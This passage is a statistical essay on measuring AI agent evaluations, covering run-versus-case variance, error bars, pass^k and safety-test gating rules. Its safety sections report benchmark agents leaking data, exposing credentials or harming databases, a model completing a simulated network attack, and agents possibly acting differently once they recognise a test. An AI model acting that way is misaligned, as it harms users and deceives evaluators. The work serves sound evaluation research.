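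The two parts add up:

Var(headline) = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN),

where E is the average over all the tasks from which the cases come. N appears only in the second term. More runs give a better estimate of p for the cases in the test, but no information about the tasks outside it.

The evaluator can estimate the total uncertainty from the case averages alone, because they reflect both differences between cases and variation between runs. In the ten-case example, the variance of these averages is 0.123, so the standard error is the square root of 0.123/10, or 11.1 percentage points. To separate the two sources, the evaluator takes each case's observed success rate c/N, averages (c/N)(1 − c/N) over the cases and multiplies by N/(N − 1), because the uncorrected average understates the within-case variance when N is small. This gives a within-case variance of 0.15. With five runs per case, the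 between-case variance is then 0.123 − 0.15/5 = 0.093.

With these two variances, the expected standard errors for ten cases are:

| Runs per case | Error for tasks like these | Error for these ten cases only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6 points | 12.2 points |
| 5 | 11.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 10.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 9.6 points | 0 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much repeated runs reduce variance when success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-case variance is then 1/12 and the within-case variance 1/6. Compared with one run per case, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

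He also warns against lowering the temperature to remove within-case variance. In his example, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, so at temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer and every p becomes 0 or 1. The within-case variance disappears, but the between-case variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is unchanged. With many runs, it is three times as high as at the original temperature.

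### This benchmark, or tasks like these

Milletarì and Kundu simulate the difference between the possible errors. They draw success probabilities for 20 cases evenly from 0 to 1 and simulate runs of each. With 20 runs per case, the overall success rate is 48.25%, and the same 400 results give three standard errors:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs grouped by case | 0.073 | 34% to 63% |
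| All 400 runs treated as separate cases | 0.025 | 43% to 53% |
| Within-case part alone | 0.020 | 44% to 52% |

The first row gives the right error for conclusions about tasks like these, and the last row gives the right error for conclusions about these 20 cases only. The pooled error, in the middle row, is right for neither purpose. For pass/fail results, the variance of a single run on a randomly drawn case is τ² + E[p(1 − p)]. The pooled calculation divides this sum by MN, which treats every repeat run as a new case. That makes the error too small for the wider set of tasks and slightly too large for the fixed benchmark. When Milletarì and Kundu increase the runs to 100 per case, the pooled error keeps shrinking, while the grouped error levels off.

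The right target depends on how the result will be used. A company that automates 200 recurring workflows and tests all 200 doesn't need to generalize to other tasks. Someone who uses a coding benchmark to predict how an agent will handle a different code base does, and should use the grouped error. That error still assumes that the cases are drawn at random from the tasks of interest, but benchmark authors usually choose them deliberately. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of cases.

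### Clustered standard errors

Statisticians call results that belong together a cluster, and the usual correction for them is the clustered standard error. Miller gives it as

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where n is the number of results, s̄ is their mean and SE₀ is the error for n unrelated results. The sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same cluster. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

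When each case is a cluster of runs, this is nearly the same as working from the case averages. For the ten-case example, it gives 10.6 points instead of 11.1. The difference comes from small-sample corrections and disappears when there are many cases.

Miller measured the effect of clusters of related questions. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 in MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and only 1.10 in the reading test RACE-H. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for evaluation statistics, attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, which Miller didn't measure. On repeated answers, he says only that a pooled standard error is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the right value as the data grow, and that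 the evaluator should use each question's average score.

Inspect does this by default, so its `stderr` metric gives 11.1 points for the ten-case example. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an option to switch the reducer off, in which case `stderr` receives all fifty runs separately and gives the pooled error. The `cluster` option groups results by a field in the case's metadata, such as its category. It is useful even with the default averaging, because cases can be related too. For example, several cases may use the same customer database, and an agent that misreads one table might fail them all.

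### Four numbers after a plus-or-minus sign

"31.4% ± 1.0%" can mean several things. Bjarnason and colleagues print it for DeepSWE-preview in their own harness at temperature 1.0, after ten passes over the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Their number is the standard deviation of the ten scores, and the other common choices follow from the same data:

| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
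| Standard deviation | 1.0 point | Typical distance of a single pass from the average |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.3 points | Typical error of the ten-pass average |
| 95% confidence interval | 30.7% to 32.1% | An interval from a method that captures the true average 95% of the time |
| Range | 28.8% to 32.4% | The lowest and highest of the ten scores |

Adding passes doesn't systematically change the standard deviation, but it shrinks the standard error and the confidence interval, and it tends to widen the range. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations for five passes, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty, so ranges from different numbers of passes aren't comparable. Across the team's twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the range was between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

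Papers differ in what they report after the ± sign. *AgentLens* gives the standard deviation of repeated scores, while Milletarì and Kundu give a standard error. Without a label, a reader could mistake the 1.0 above for a standard error and think the average is three times as uncertain as it is.

All four numbers in the table apply only to these 500 issues, because every pass uses the same ones. The error for a wider set of similar issues must also include variation from the choice of issues. A score of 31.4% from a single pass over 500 randomly drawn issues has a total standard error of √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points. Subtracting the variance between passes (1.0²) from the total variance (2.1²) leaves a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of issues. More passes do not reduce this part, which is almost six times the 0.3 in the table.

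### How many passes detect an improvement

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether its score has really risen. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes over the benchmark each version needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ/Δ)².

σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true improvement. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these values, the formula becomes n ≥ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². The columns below correspond to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations the team observed.

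| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 passes | 9 passes | 13 passes |
| 5 points | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |

Halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 passes per version, or 36,000 runs for two versions on 500 issues.

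The formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ, but in practice σ is a rough estimate. If a single configuration has a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten passes, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.0 to 2.7 points, and the number of passes needed to detect a one-point difference ranges from 17 to 118. The entries of one to three passes are also too low. An evaluator can't estimate σ from one pass per version, and with two or three passes, a t-test requires a much larger difference than a test based on the normal distribution.

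The larger omission is the variation that comes from the choice of cases. The calculation is for detecting an improvement on the same 500 issues, but a change to an agent usually helps with some tasks and harms others, so the average improvement depends on which issues are chosen. Suppose the true change in success probability varies between issues with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average change over 500 randomly drawn issues then has a standard error of 0.2/√500, or 0.9 percentage points, even after unlimited runs. The average improvement on issues like these would have to be at least 2.5 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

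The evaluator can at least avoid adding unnecessary error. Two agents tested on the same cases usually find the same ones hard, so one should take the difference case by case and calculate the standard error of those differences. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance. If the two agents' case scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, his formula for the paired error halves the variance of the difference. (His worked example says a third, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

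Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on the five companies of Thinkingbox-Bench. On the bank's support desk, the success rate rises from 47.9% ± 3.0 to 62.4% ± 3.4, and they report the gap as 14.5 ± 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give the gap an error of 4.5 points. The reported 1.2 is almost exactly what run-to-run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per case, and the gap errors for the other four companies match run-to-run noise in the same way. The scores' errors therefore seem to apply to similar tasks in general, while the gap's error seems to apply only to the 104 cases tested. The right error for the gap on similar tasks is probably between 1.2 and 4.5 points.

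### Intraclass correlation

An evaluator may also want one number for how much of the variation comes from the cases and how much from the runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to judge the reliability of a measurement:

ICC = between-case variance / (between-case variance + within-case variance).

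The measure is 1 if each case gives the same result on every run but results differ between cases. It is 0 if all cases have the same success probability. Following a guideline from medical research, the team calls values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

Agents made 64 attempts at each of the 165 questions in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark and at each of 50 questions from a second benchmark, FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tool use and have three levels of difficulty, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. An LLM judge marked the answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. Both models in the table had web search. The last column is calculated from the published between-case variance and ICC.

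| Test | Model | Success rate | ICC | Within-case variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 |

On level 3, GPT-5's results vary more than twice as much as GPT-4o's between runs of the same question (last column). GPT-4o is more repeatable because it nearly always fails. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, since the ICC doubles from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But GPT-4o's ICC is low because its success probabilities are nearly all close to zero, which leaves little variance between questions.

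The ICC depends on the mix of case difficulty as much as on the agent. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 on every case has an ICC of 0. If half the cases are replaced with hard ones on which it succeeds with probability 0.1, the ICC rises to 0.64, although the within-case variance stays at 0.09 on every case. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every case also has an ICC of 0, so following the team's advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves would mean rejecting some excellent agents. Within-case variance is a better measure of how much an agent's results vary, and the ICC is more useful for deciding how many runs a particular test needs.

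Mustahsan and colleagues report that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's first two levels and after about 32 on the third. With fewer runs it is too high. For GPT-4o on level 3, it falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this fall comes from their formula, although they describe it as regression to the mean. The formula uses the variance of the question averages as the between-case variance, but that variance also includes the within-case variance divided by the number of runs. For GPT-5 on level 1, this excess alone would raise the ICC from 0.774 at 64 runs to 0.796 at two, close to the published 0.797. Subtracting the excess removes this bias. In the ten-case example, the correction lowers the ICC from 0.45 to 0.38.

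The standard error formula printed in the paper is also the pooled one, but the published intervals evidently don't use it. For GPT-4o on level 1, the formula would give 22.7% ± 1.4 points, while the published interval is ± 8.7 points.

### Error bars for all-run and majority headlines

An all-run or majority headline needs its own error, because the rule changes how much each case's grade can vary. For a case with success probability p, Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the unbiased pass^k estimator from N runs:

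Var = Σ [C(k,r) × C(N−k, k−r) / C(N,k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r = 1 to k.

The estimator averages over all groups of k runs. The expression in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs. Two such groups contain 2k − r different runs, so both succeed with probability p^(2k−r). If they shared no runs, this probability would be p^(2k), and the difference is the covariance that the shared runs create. The formula reduces to p(1 − p)/N for k = 1 and to p^k × (1 − p^k), the variance of a single pass/fail result with probability p^k, for k = N.

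With p = 0.8 and ten runs, the standard error of the per-run success rate is 13 points. For pass^8, whose true value is 16.8%, the same ten runs give a standard error of 30 points.

A majority grade is also a single pass/fail result. If q is the probability that most runs succeed, its variance is q(1 − q). At p = 0.9 with five runs, the variance is 0.008, compared with 0.018 for the mean. At p = 0.5, it stays at 0.25 however many runs the evaluator makes, while the variance of the mean is 0.05 with five runs and keeps falling as runs are added. The error of a headline score based on majority grades therefore depends heavily on how many cases have p close to 0.5.

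For a whole benchmark, the evaluator again has two possible targets. The third column below is calculated from the spread of the ten case grades. The last column includes only run-to-run variation and is calculated using the observed success rates as the true probabilities.

| Rule | Headline | Error for tasks like these | Error for these ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs | 30% | 15.3 points | 7.7 points |
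| Per-run mean | 64% | 11.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Majority | 70% | 15.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Any run | 90% | 10.0 points | 5.6 points |

The last entry for the mean is 4.9 here rather than the earlier 5.5 because this calculation leaves out the correction for a small number of runs. It also assigns zero variance to the four cases with zero or five successes, although the agent's true success probability on them may not be exactly 0 or 1. The errors in the last column are therefore probably too low for every rule.

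Turning a standard error into a confidence interval is risky with only ten cases, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the evaluator knows the variance. Inspect's `ci` metric uses Student's t distribution instead, which gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten cases and an interval from 39% to 89% for the mean. For the all-run headline, where three of the ten cases pass, the same method gives −5% to 65%. UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, `ci_wilson`, for pass/fail scores because it always stays between 0 and 100%. For the same three passes, it runs from 11% to 60%.

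The Wilson interval suits all-run and majority grades, which are 0 or 1 for each case. It is less suitable for per-run means, because a case can average a fraction such as 0.6. Miller notes that error formulas for pass/fail data tend to give intervals that are too wide for fractional scores.

*Don't Pass@k* proposes a Bayesian interval, which combines the observed results with a prior distribution for the success probability. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, four successes in five runs give a 95% interval from 36% to 96%. Five runs provide very little information about a single case, whichever method the evaluator uses.

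### Where the variance sits in AgentLens

*AgentLens* publishes enough detail to calculate these quantities for a real coding agent. The five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 cases passed the formal check as follows:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The agent passed 116 of 160 runs, or 72.5%. The within-case variance is 0.128 and the between-case variance is 0.074, so the ICC is 0.37. All of the observed within-case variance comes from the 16 mixed cases, and two thirds of it comes from the nine with two or three successes. The transcripts of those nine are a good place to start for a developer who wants steadier results.

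The standard error of the 72.5% is 2.8 points as a measure of performance on these 32 cases and 5.6 points as an estimate for similar tasks. The second figure may be too low, because the 32 cases are 16 scenarios, each tested with a neutral and a rude simulated user. If the agent did equally well with both users in every scenario, there would be only 16 independent results and the error would be 7.9 points. *AgentLens* doesn't publish how results for the two users compare within each scenario, but an evaluator with the data could calculate standard errors clustered by scenario.

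Half the cases can be mixed even though the benchmark's overall quality score has a standard deviation of only 0.94. Given the within-case variance, the pass rate should have a standard deviation of 6.3 points between repeats. The quality score averages the pass rate with five other measures, so a 6.3-point change in the pass rate moves the score by about one point.

### Splitting a budget between cases and runs

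Suppose an evaluator can afford B runs in total and wants the average for tasks like these. Since MN = B, the variance is τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/B. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the budget, and the first falls as M rises. The best division is therefore as many cases as possible, with one run each. With the variances from the ten-case example, fifty runs give these standard errors:

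| Division of fifty runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 cases, 5 runs each | 11.1 points |
| 25 cases, 2 runs each | 8.2 points |
| 50 cases, 1 run each | 7.0 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues find that the standard error is 68% lower with 100 cases run four times each than with 10 cases run 40 times each. They assume that the between-case variance is five times the within-case variance, which would mean an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. The result hardly depends on this ratio, since the standard error is still 65% lower if the two variances are equal.

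That calculation assumes new cases take no work to add. If building and checking a case takes as much work as R runs, the best number of runs per case is √(R × within-case variance / between-case variance). With the ten-case variances and R = 20, this is 5.7, so five or six runs per case would be sensible. An evaluator needs at least two runs on some cases to estimate the two variances, and a small pilot is enough for a rough answer.

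Once the evaluator has used every available case, only more runs can reduce the error. They help most on mixed cases, which pass on some runs and fail on others, because a case that always gives the same result has no run-to-run variation to average out. The evaluator can use a pilot to find the mixed cases, give them extra runs, and average within each case before averaging across cases so that every case keeps the same weight. Leaving the pilot out of the published score avoids a bias from choosing the number of runs after seeing some of the results.

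An unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k runs per case. If each run of a case passes independently with probability p, the chance that k runs all pass is p^k, a polynomial of degree k. The expected value of any score calculated from N pass/fail runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, so with fewer than k runs no formula can be unbiased for every value of p.

Beyond that minimum, adding cases can still improve precision more than adding runs per case. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error of a pass^5 estimate from 500 runs is 3.7 points with 100 cases of five runs each and 4.3 points with 50 cases of ten. Milletarì and Kundu leave the question of how to divide a run budget to future work. For related results on the variance of these estimators, they cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*.

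## Safety tests, where one bad run may decide

Suppose an agent with access to a company's database wrongly deletes records in one run out of five. If an evaluator runs the case five times and marks it harmful when any run is harmful, they catch the problem 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If they take a majority vote of the five runs instead, they mark the case safe 94% of the time.

Safety tests use the same formulas as capability tests, but the runs outvoted under a majority rule matter more. When an agent fails to book a flight, the user can often try again and succeed. If an agent deletes database records, a later run in which it leaves the database alone doesn't restore them. The any-run rule is the most lenient rule when the counted event is success, but it becomes the strictest when that event is harm.

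### How often each rule detects harm

The table gives the chance that a case is graded harmful, for different true rates of harm per run.

| Harm rate per run | Majority of 5 runs | Any of 5 runs | Any of 20 runs | Any of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0.01% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% | 99% | above 99.9% |

Adding runs makes the majority rule worse at detecting occasional harm. With 21 runs, the rule grades a case with a 20% harm rate as safe 99.9% of the time.

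Under the worst-case rule, the reported rate of harm can rise with the number of runs per case, even when the agent is the same. If an agent does harm on 1% of runs in every case, an evaluator who makes five runs per case will report harm on about 5% of cases, and one who makes a hundred will report about 63%. A developer who wants a good result therefore has a reason to make fewer runs.

Evaluators can remove this difference by converting their results to a common number of runs. The pass@k formula does this if c is the number of harmful runs. For example, if one of 100 runs is harmful, a random group of five has a 5% chance of including it, and that figure can be compared with the result of a test that made only five runs.

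Grading errors add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly reports harm on 1% of harmless runs, a perfectly safe agent also fails 63% of its cases after 100 runs each.

### What a clean record can show

If the grader is right, one harmful run proves that the agent can do harm on that case. Harmless runs limit how high the harm rate is likely to be, but no number of them can prove that it is zero.

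With a harm rate of h per run, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − h)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for h gives the 95% upper bound:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an agent does no harm in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harm is close to 3/n for large n. Five clean runs are weak evidence of safety, since an agent that does harm on 45% of its runs would still produce them one time in twenty.

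Runs on different cases can be added together, but the bound then applies to the average harm rate across cases. Five clean runs on each of ten cases make fifty, which puts the average below 5.8%. One of the ten could still have a harm rate of 45%, since the average would be 4.5% if the other nine were at zero.

### When harm repeats on the same cases

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 212 software tasks that each contain an opportunity to do a specific kind of harm, such as exposing fake credentials or overwriting protected data. Programs, rather than an LLM judge, inspect files, databases and server logs to establish whether the harm occurred. A run counts as harmful even if the agent repairs the damage or refuses to continue afterwards.

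An agent can also avoid harm by being too weak to complete the task. Feng and colleagues therefore gave each task a harmless twin with a similar workflow. They tested 51 agents, each pairing one of 11 models with one of five harnesses, and ran every task and every twin four times with each agent. A task counts for an agent only if the agent completed the twin in all four runs. The attack success rate is the share of these tasks on which at least one of the four runs was harmful.

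This headline counts a task only if all four of its twin runs succeed, and one harmful run is enough to fail the task. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness passed 92.0% of the twins and did harm on 20.9% of the remaining tasks. The twin requirement excluded about 10% of all agent-task combinations, so the headline leaves out any harm the agents did on them.

Feng and colleagues also used the four runs to calculate what the attack success rate would have been with fewer runs. The second column below gives their results across all agents. The third column gives the rates expected if every task had the same 46% chance of harm on each run. The last column uses the ten-case example, counting its successes as harmful runs.

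| Runs per case | V3AST-Bench | Same chance on every case | Ten-case example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 46% | 64% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 71% | 79% |
| 3 | 53.4% | 84% | 85% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 91% | 88% |

The rise in V3AST-Bench is small because harm mostly recurred on the same tasks. Of the 9,697 combinations of agent and task that counted, 45% had no harmful runs, 37% had four, and 18% had a mixture of harmful and harmless runs. Further runs can add failures only in the mixed group, because a combination that is always harmful already fails on the first run and one that is never harmful doesn't fail at all.

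If a case has harm rate p, a second run changes its grade from safe to harmful with probability p(1 − p), because the first run must be harmless and the second harmful. The average of p(1 − p) over the cases is therefore the expected rise in the share of cases graded harmful from one run to two. This average is also the within-case variance from the previous section. It is 0.05 in V3AST-Bench and 0.15 in the ten-case example, matching the rises of 5 and 15 points.

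One run per task would therefore have given a fair estimate of the overall level of harm, but not of the harm on every task. In 601 combinations, exactly one of the four runs was harmful, and a single run would have missed the harm in about three quarters of them. Feng and colleagues point out that four harmless runs don't prove a combination safe, because the upper bound on its probability of harm is still 53%. Going from one run to four raised the attack success rate by 5.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 14.8 for Qwen3.7-Max.

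More runs can't correct for an agent that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Feng and colleagues warn that this could bias the results in either direction. An agent that suspects a safety test may become overcautious, while one that suspects a test of skill may put finishing the task ahead of safety.

### A stable total with changing cases

As with majority grades, a steady overall result in a safety test can hide changes in individual cases. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use "skills", reusable packages of instructions, scripts and other files. In each of its 155 cases, the user's request is harmless, but the material around the skill could lead the agent to do something unsafe. A script written for each case checks whether the agent acted unsafely.

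To see how much the results depend on chance, the researchers took 60 of the cases, ten from each of six risk areas, and ran them three times with GPT-5.4 in Codex (OpenAI's coding harness, not the 2021 model of the same name). The table gives the number of cases in which the agent did harm.

| Area of risk | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
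| Exceeding its authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Execution and runtime | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data boundaries | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 29 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall rate is reasonably robust, and the totals support that, with 25 harmful results in each run. But some of the cases behind those totals differed. From the first run to the second, harmful results rose by a total of six across two areas and fell by a total of six across three others, so at least 12 of the 60 cases changed. The true number may be higher, because opposite changes within an area cancel out. A developer who fixed every case that failed in the first run would have missed at least six that failed in the second.

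The instability matters most under the worst-case rule. The average over the three runs is 44%. Based on the counts in the table, the share of cases with at least one harmful run could be anywhere from 55% to 92% (33 to 55 of the 60), depending on how much the harmful cases overlap between runs.

Jin and colleagues also compare the 30 finer categories of risk. In 27 of them, the number of harmful cases varied by no more than one across the three runs. This is weak evidence of stability, because each category has only two cases. If every case had an independent 44% chance of harm on each run, about 22 categories would still vary by no more than one. A more informative result is that 16 categories had the same count in all three runs, compared with about five expected by chance. Many cases therefore seem to give the same result each time, while a sizeable minority change.

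V3AST-Bench shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Qwen3.7-Max's overall harm rate had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across the four repeats, yet 286 of its 964 harness-task combinations (30%) had mixed results.

### The Singapore–Korea test of data leakage

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published a joint test of whether AI agents leak data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine jobs, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or answering a customer about a delayed laptop. The agent comes across sensitive data along the way and has to keep it from people who shouldn't see it.

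Each institute wrote six of the scenarios and built its own testing software. Both ran every scenario ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs in all. An LLM judge checked each run against a list of yes/no criteria for correctness and safety, such as whether an email to an outside company contained an internal note.

The institutes graded each scenario's ten runs separately instead of combining them into one grade. Within a run, they used a worst-case rule: a run was fully safe only if it met every safety criterion that applied. They then averaged over runs and reported the share that were fully safe, fully correct, or both, as well as the share of individual criteria met. The ranges below cover the three models, the two sets of scenarios and the two institutes.

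| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria met | 80% | 100% |
| Runs that met every safety criterion | 37% | 100% |
| Runs that met every safety and correctness criterion | 15% | 58% |

Most of the gap comes from runs with only one or two faults. In Singapore's tests of the Korean scenarios, for example, Model C met 85% of the safety criteria, but only 37% of its runs were fully safe and 19% were both fully safe and fully correct. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the agents handled data fairly well. The finding that they rarely did a whole job correctly and safely depends on requiring each run to meet every criterion.

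For one part of the test, the published details are enough to apply other rules across runs as well. When the Korean institute tested three models on the six Singapore scenarios, it had 18 pairs of model and scenario, with ten runs each:

| Rule for "fully correct and safe" | Result |
|---|---|
| All ten runs | 1 of 18 pairs (6%) |
| Share of runs | 46 of 180 runs (26%) |
| At least one of ten runs | 10 of 18 pairs (56%) |

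On eight of the pairs, the agent had no fully correct and safe run in ten attempts. This points to a consistent problem with the scenario or the agent, which the 26% alone doesn't show.

On the same six scenarios, all 60 of Model B's runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea were fully safe, so the share of safe runs differs by less than two percentage points. Under a rule that fails a scenario for any unsafe run, Model B would pass six of six scenarios in Singapore and five of six in Korea, a gap of 17 points caused by one missed criterion out of 274. The average is better for comparing the two institutes' results, but a developer should look at the failed scenario.

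The treatment of incomplete runs could also affect a worst-case grade. Singapore excluded 17 of its 360 runs because they reached the step limit, so a run in which the agent leaked data early and then got stuck would not have counted. Baek and colleagues also left out safety criteria when the agent never reached the risky step. This avoids rewarding an agent that gave up, but it can leave much of the risk untested. Korea's tests of the Korean scenarios left out 19% of the safety criteria for Model C for this reason.

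### Three successes in ten attempts

In some safety tests, completing the task is the worrying result. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. It is accurate to say that the model can complete the attack (the any-run rule), that it usually fails (the majority rule), and that its success rate was 30% (the per-run mean).

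"Usually fails" is the least useful of these results to a defender, because an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders and end the attack, the 30% figure is more relevant.

The 30% success rate is also uncertain. The Wilson interval for three successes in ten attempts is 11% to 60%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts between 44% and 99%. The finding that the model can complete the attack doesn't depend on the exact rate, and no number of later failures would make it false. But reaching that finding depends on making enough attempts. Of the possible groups of three attempts from these ten, 29% contain no success, so an evaluator who had stopped after three could easily have concluded that the model couldn't complete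 the attack.

### The case for zero tolerance

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets out a method for companies that build agents. Each test case is replayed three to five times, and a new version of an agent passes only if it obeys its safety rules in every replay. For ordinary quality rules, it needs only a certain share of cases, such as 95%, to pass all their replays. If the grader can't reach a verdict on a run, the run counts as a failure under a safety rule and is left out under a quality rule.

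Song's reason for the gate is that a forbidden action in one trial out of five would still be a breach in real use. The paper gives an example, which Song says is invented, of an agent that approves product reviews. A change to its instructions raises the share of cases passed from 91.0% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in 3 of the 20 cases that test for it. Someone who looked only at the overall score would release the new version, while the gate blocks it. The same problem can arise with any average, because improvements on harmless tasks can outweigh new harm.

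With so few replays, though, a gate that fails an agent for any observed harm can still pass a harmful one. Suppose an agent does harm on 1% of runs and faces 20 safety cases with five replays each. It has a 37% chance of completing all 100 runs without harm. If the developer can submit the same version up to three times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 75%. A company that uses such a gate also needs a rule against resubmitting an unchanged agent.

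Another objection to a pass/fail gate is that it discards how often harm occurs. In V3AST-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 both did harm at least once on 176 combinations of harness and task. On these, the average share of harmful runs fell from 95.0% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.8. A rule that fails a model for any harmful run fails both models on all 176, so a developer who saw only the grades would miss the improvement. This is a good reason to publish the counts but a weaker reason to relax the gate, since an agent that does harm on about three quarters of its runs is not ready for those tasks.

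The result also doesn't show how severe a failure was. In the Singapore–Korea test, a run no longer counts as fully safe whether the agent reveals a password or an unnecessary internal note. Song keeps some of this information by sorting results into five classes, from worst to best: forbidden actions, wrong conclusions, needless refusals, justified refusals and correct results. Song limits needless refusals separately, so an agent can't pass by refusing everything. But every forbidden action still affects the gate equally, however much damage it would do.

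For less serious harm, a company could set a maximum rate instead of requiring zero. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 runs with no harm, or 473 runs with at most one harmful run. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.2% would pass the first test 55% of the time and the second 76% of the time. If the company required zero harm in 473 runs, the same agent would pass 39% of the time. More testing therefore helps a fairly safe agent pass under a maximum rate, but makes passing harder under zero tolerance.

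Some harms are unacceptable at any rate, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. For these, one harmful run is enough to block the agent, but even 299 clean runs are compatible with a harm rate of almost 1%. Song's method therefore also requires access controls outside the model, which can stop a forbidden action even if the agent attempts it.

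## When the rule changes a ranking or a release decision

Agent A succeeds 70% of the time on every one of ten cases. Agent B always succeeds on six of the cases and never on the other four. With five runs per case, their expected scores are:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run mean | 70% | 60% |
| Majority | 84% | 60% |
| Any run may pass | 99.8% | 60% |
| All runs must pass | 17% | 60% |

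A leads under three of the rules, and B leads by 43 points under the all-run rule. Both rankings are correct. A programmer who can check each result and try again should choose A, because A almost always succeeds at least once in five attempts. A company that runs the same ten jobs every night may prefer B if it knows which six jobs to give it. B never fails on those six, while A fails on each job about three nights in ten.

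### The average doesn't determine pass^k

Pass^2 is the average of p² over the cases, which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p between cases. This gives 0.7² + 0 = 0.49 for A and 0.6² + 0.24 = 0.60 for B. B is already ahead with two runs because its successes are concentrated on certain cases.

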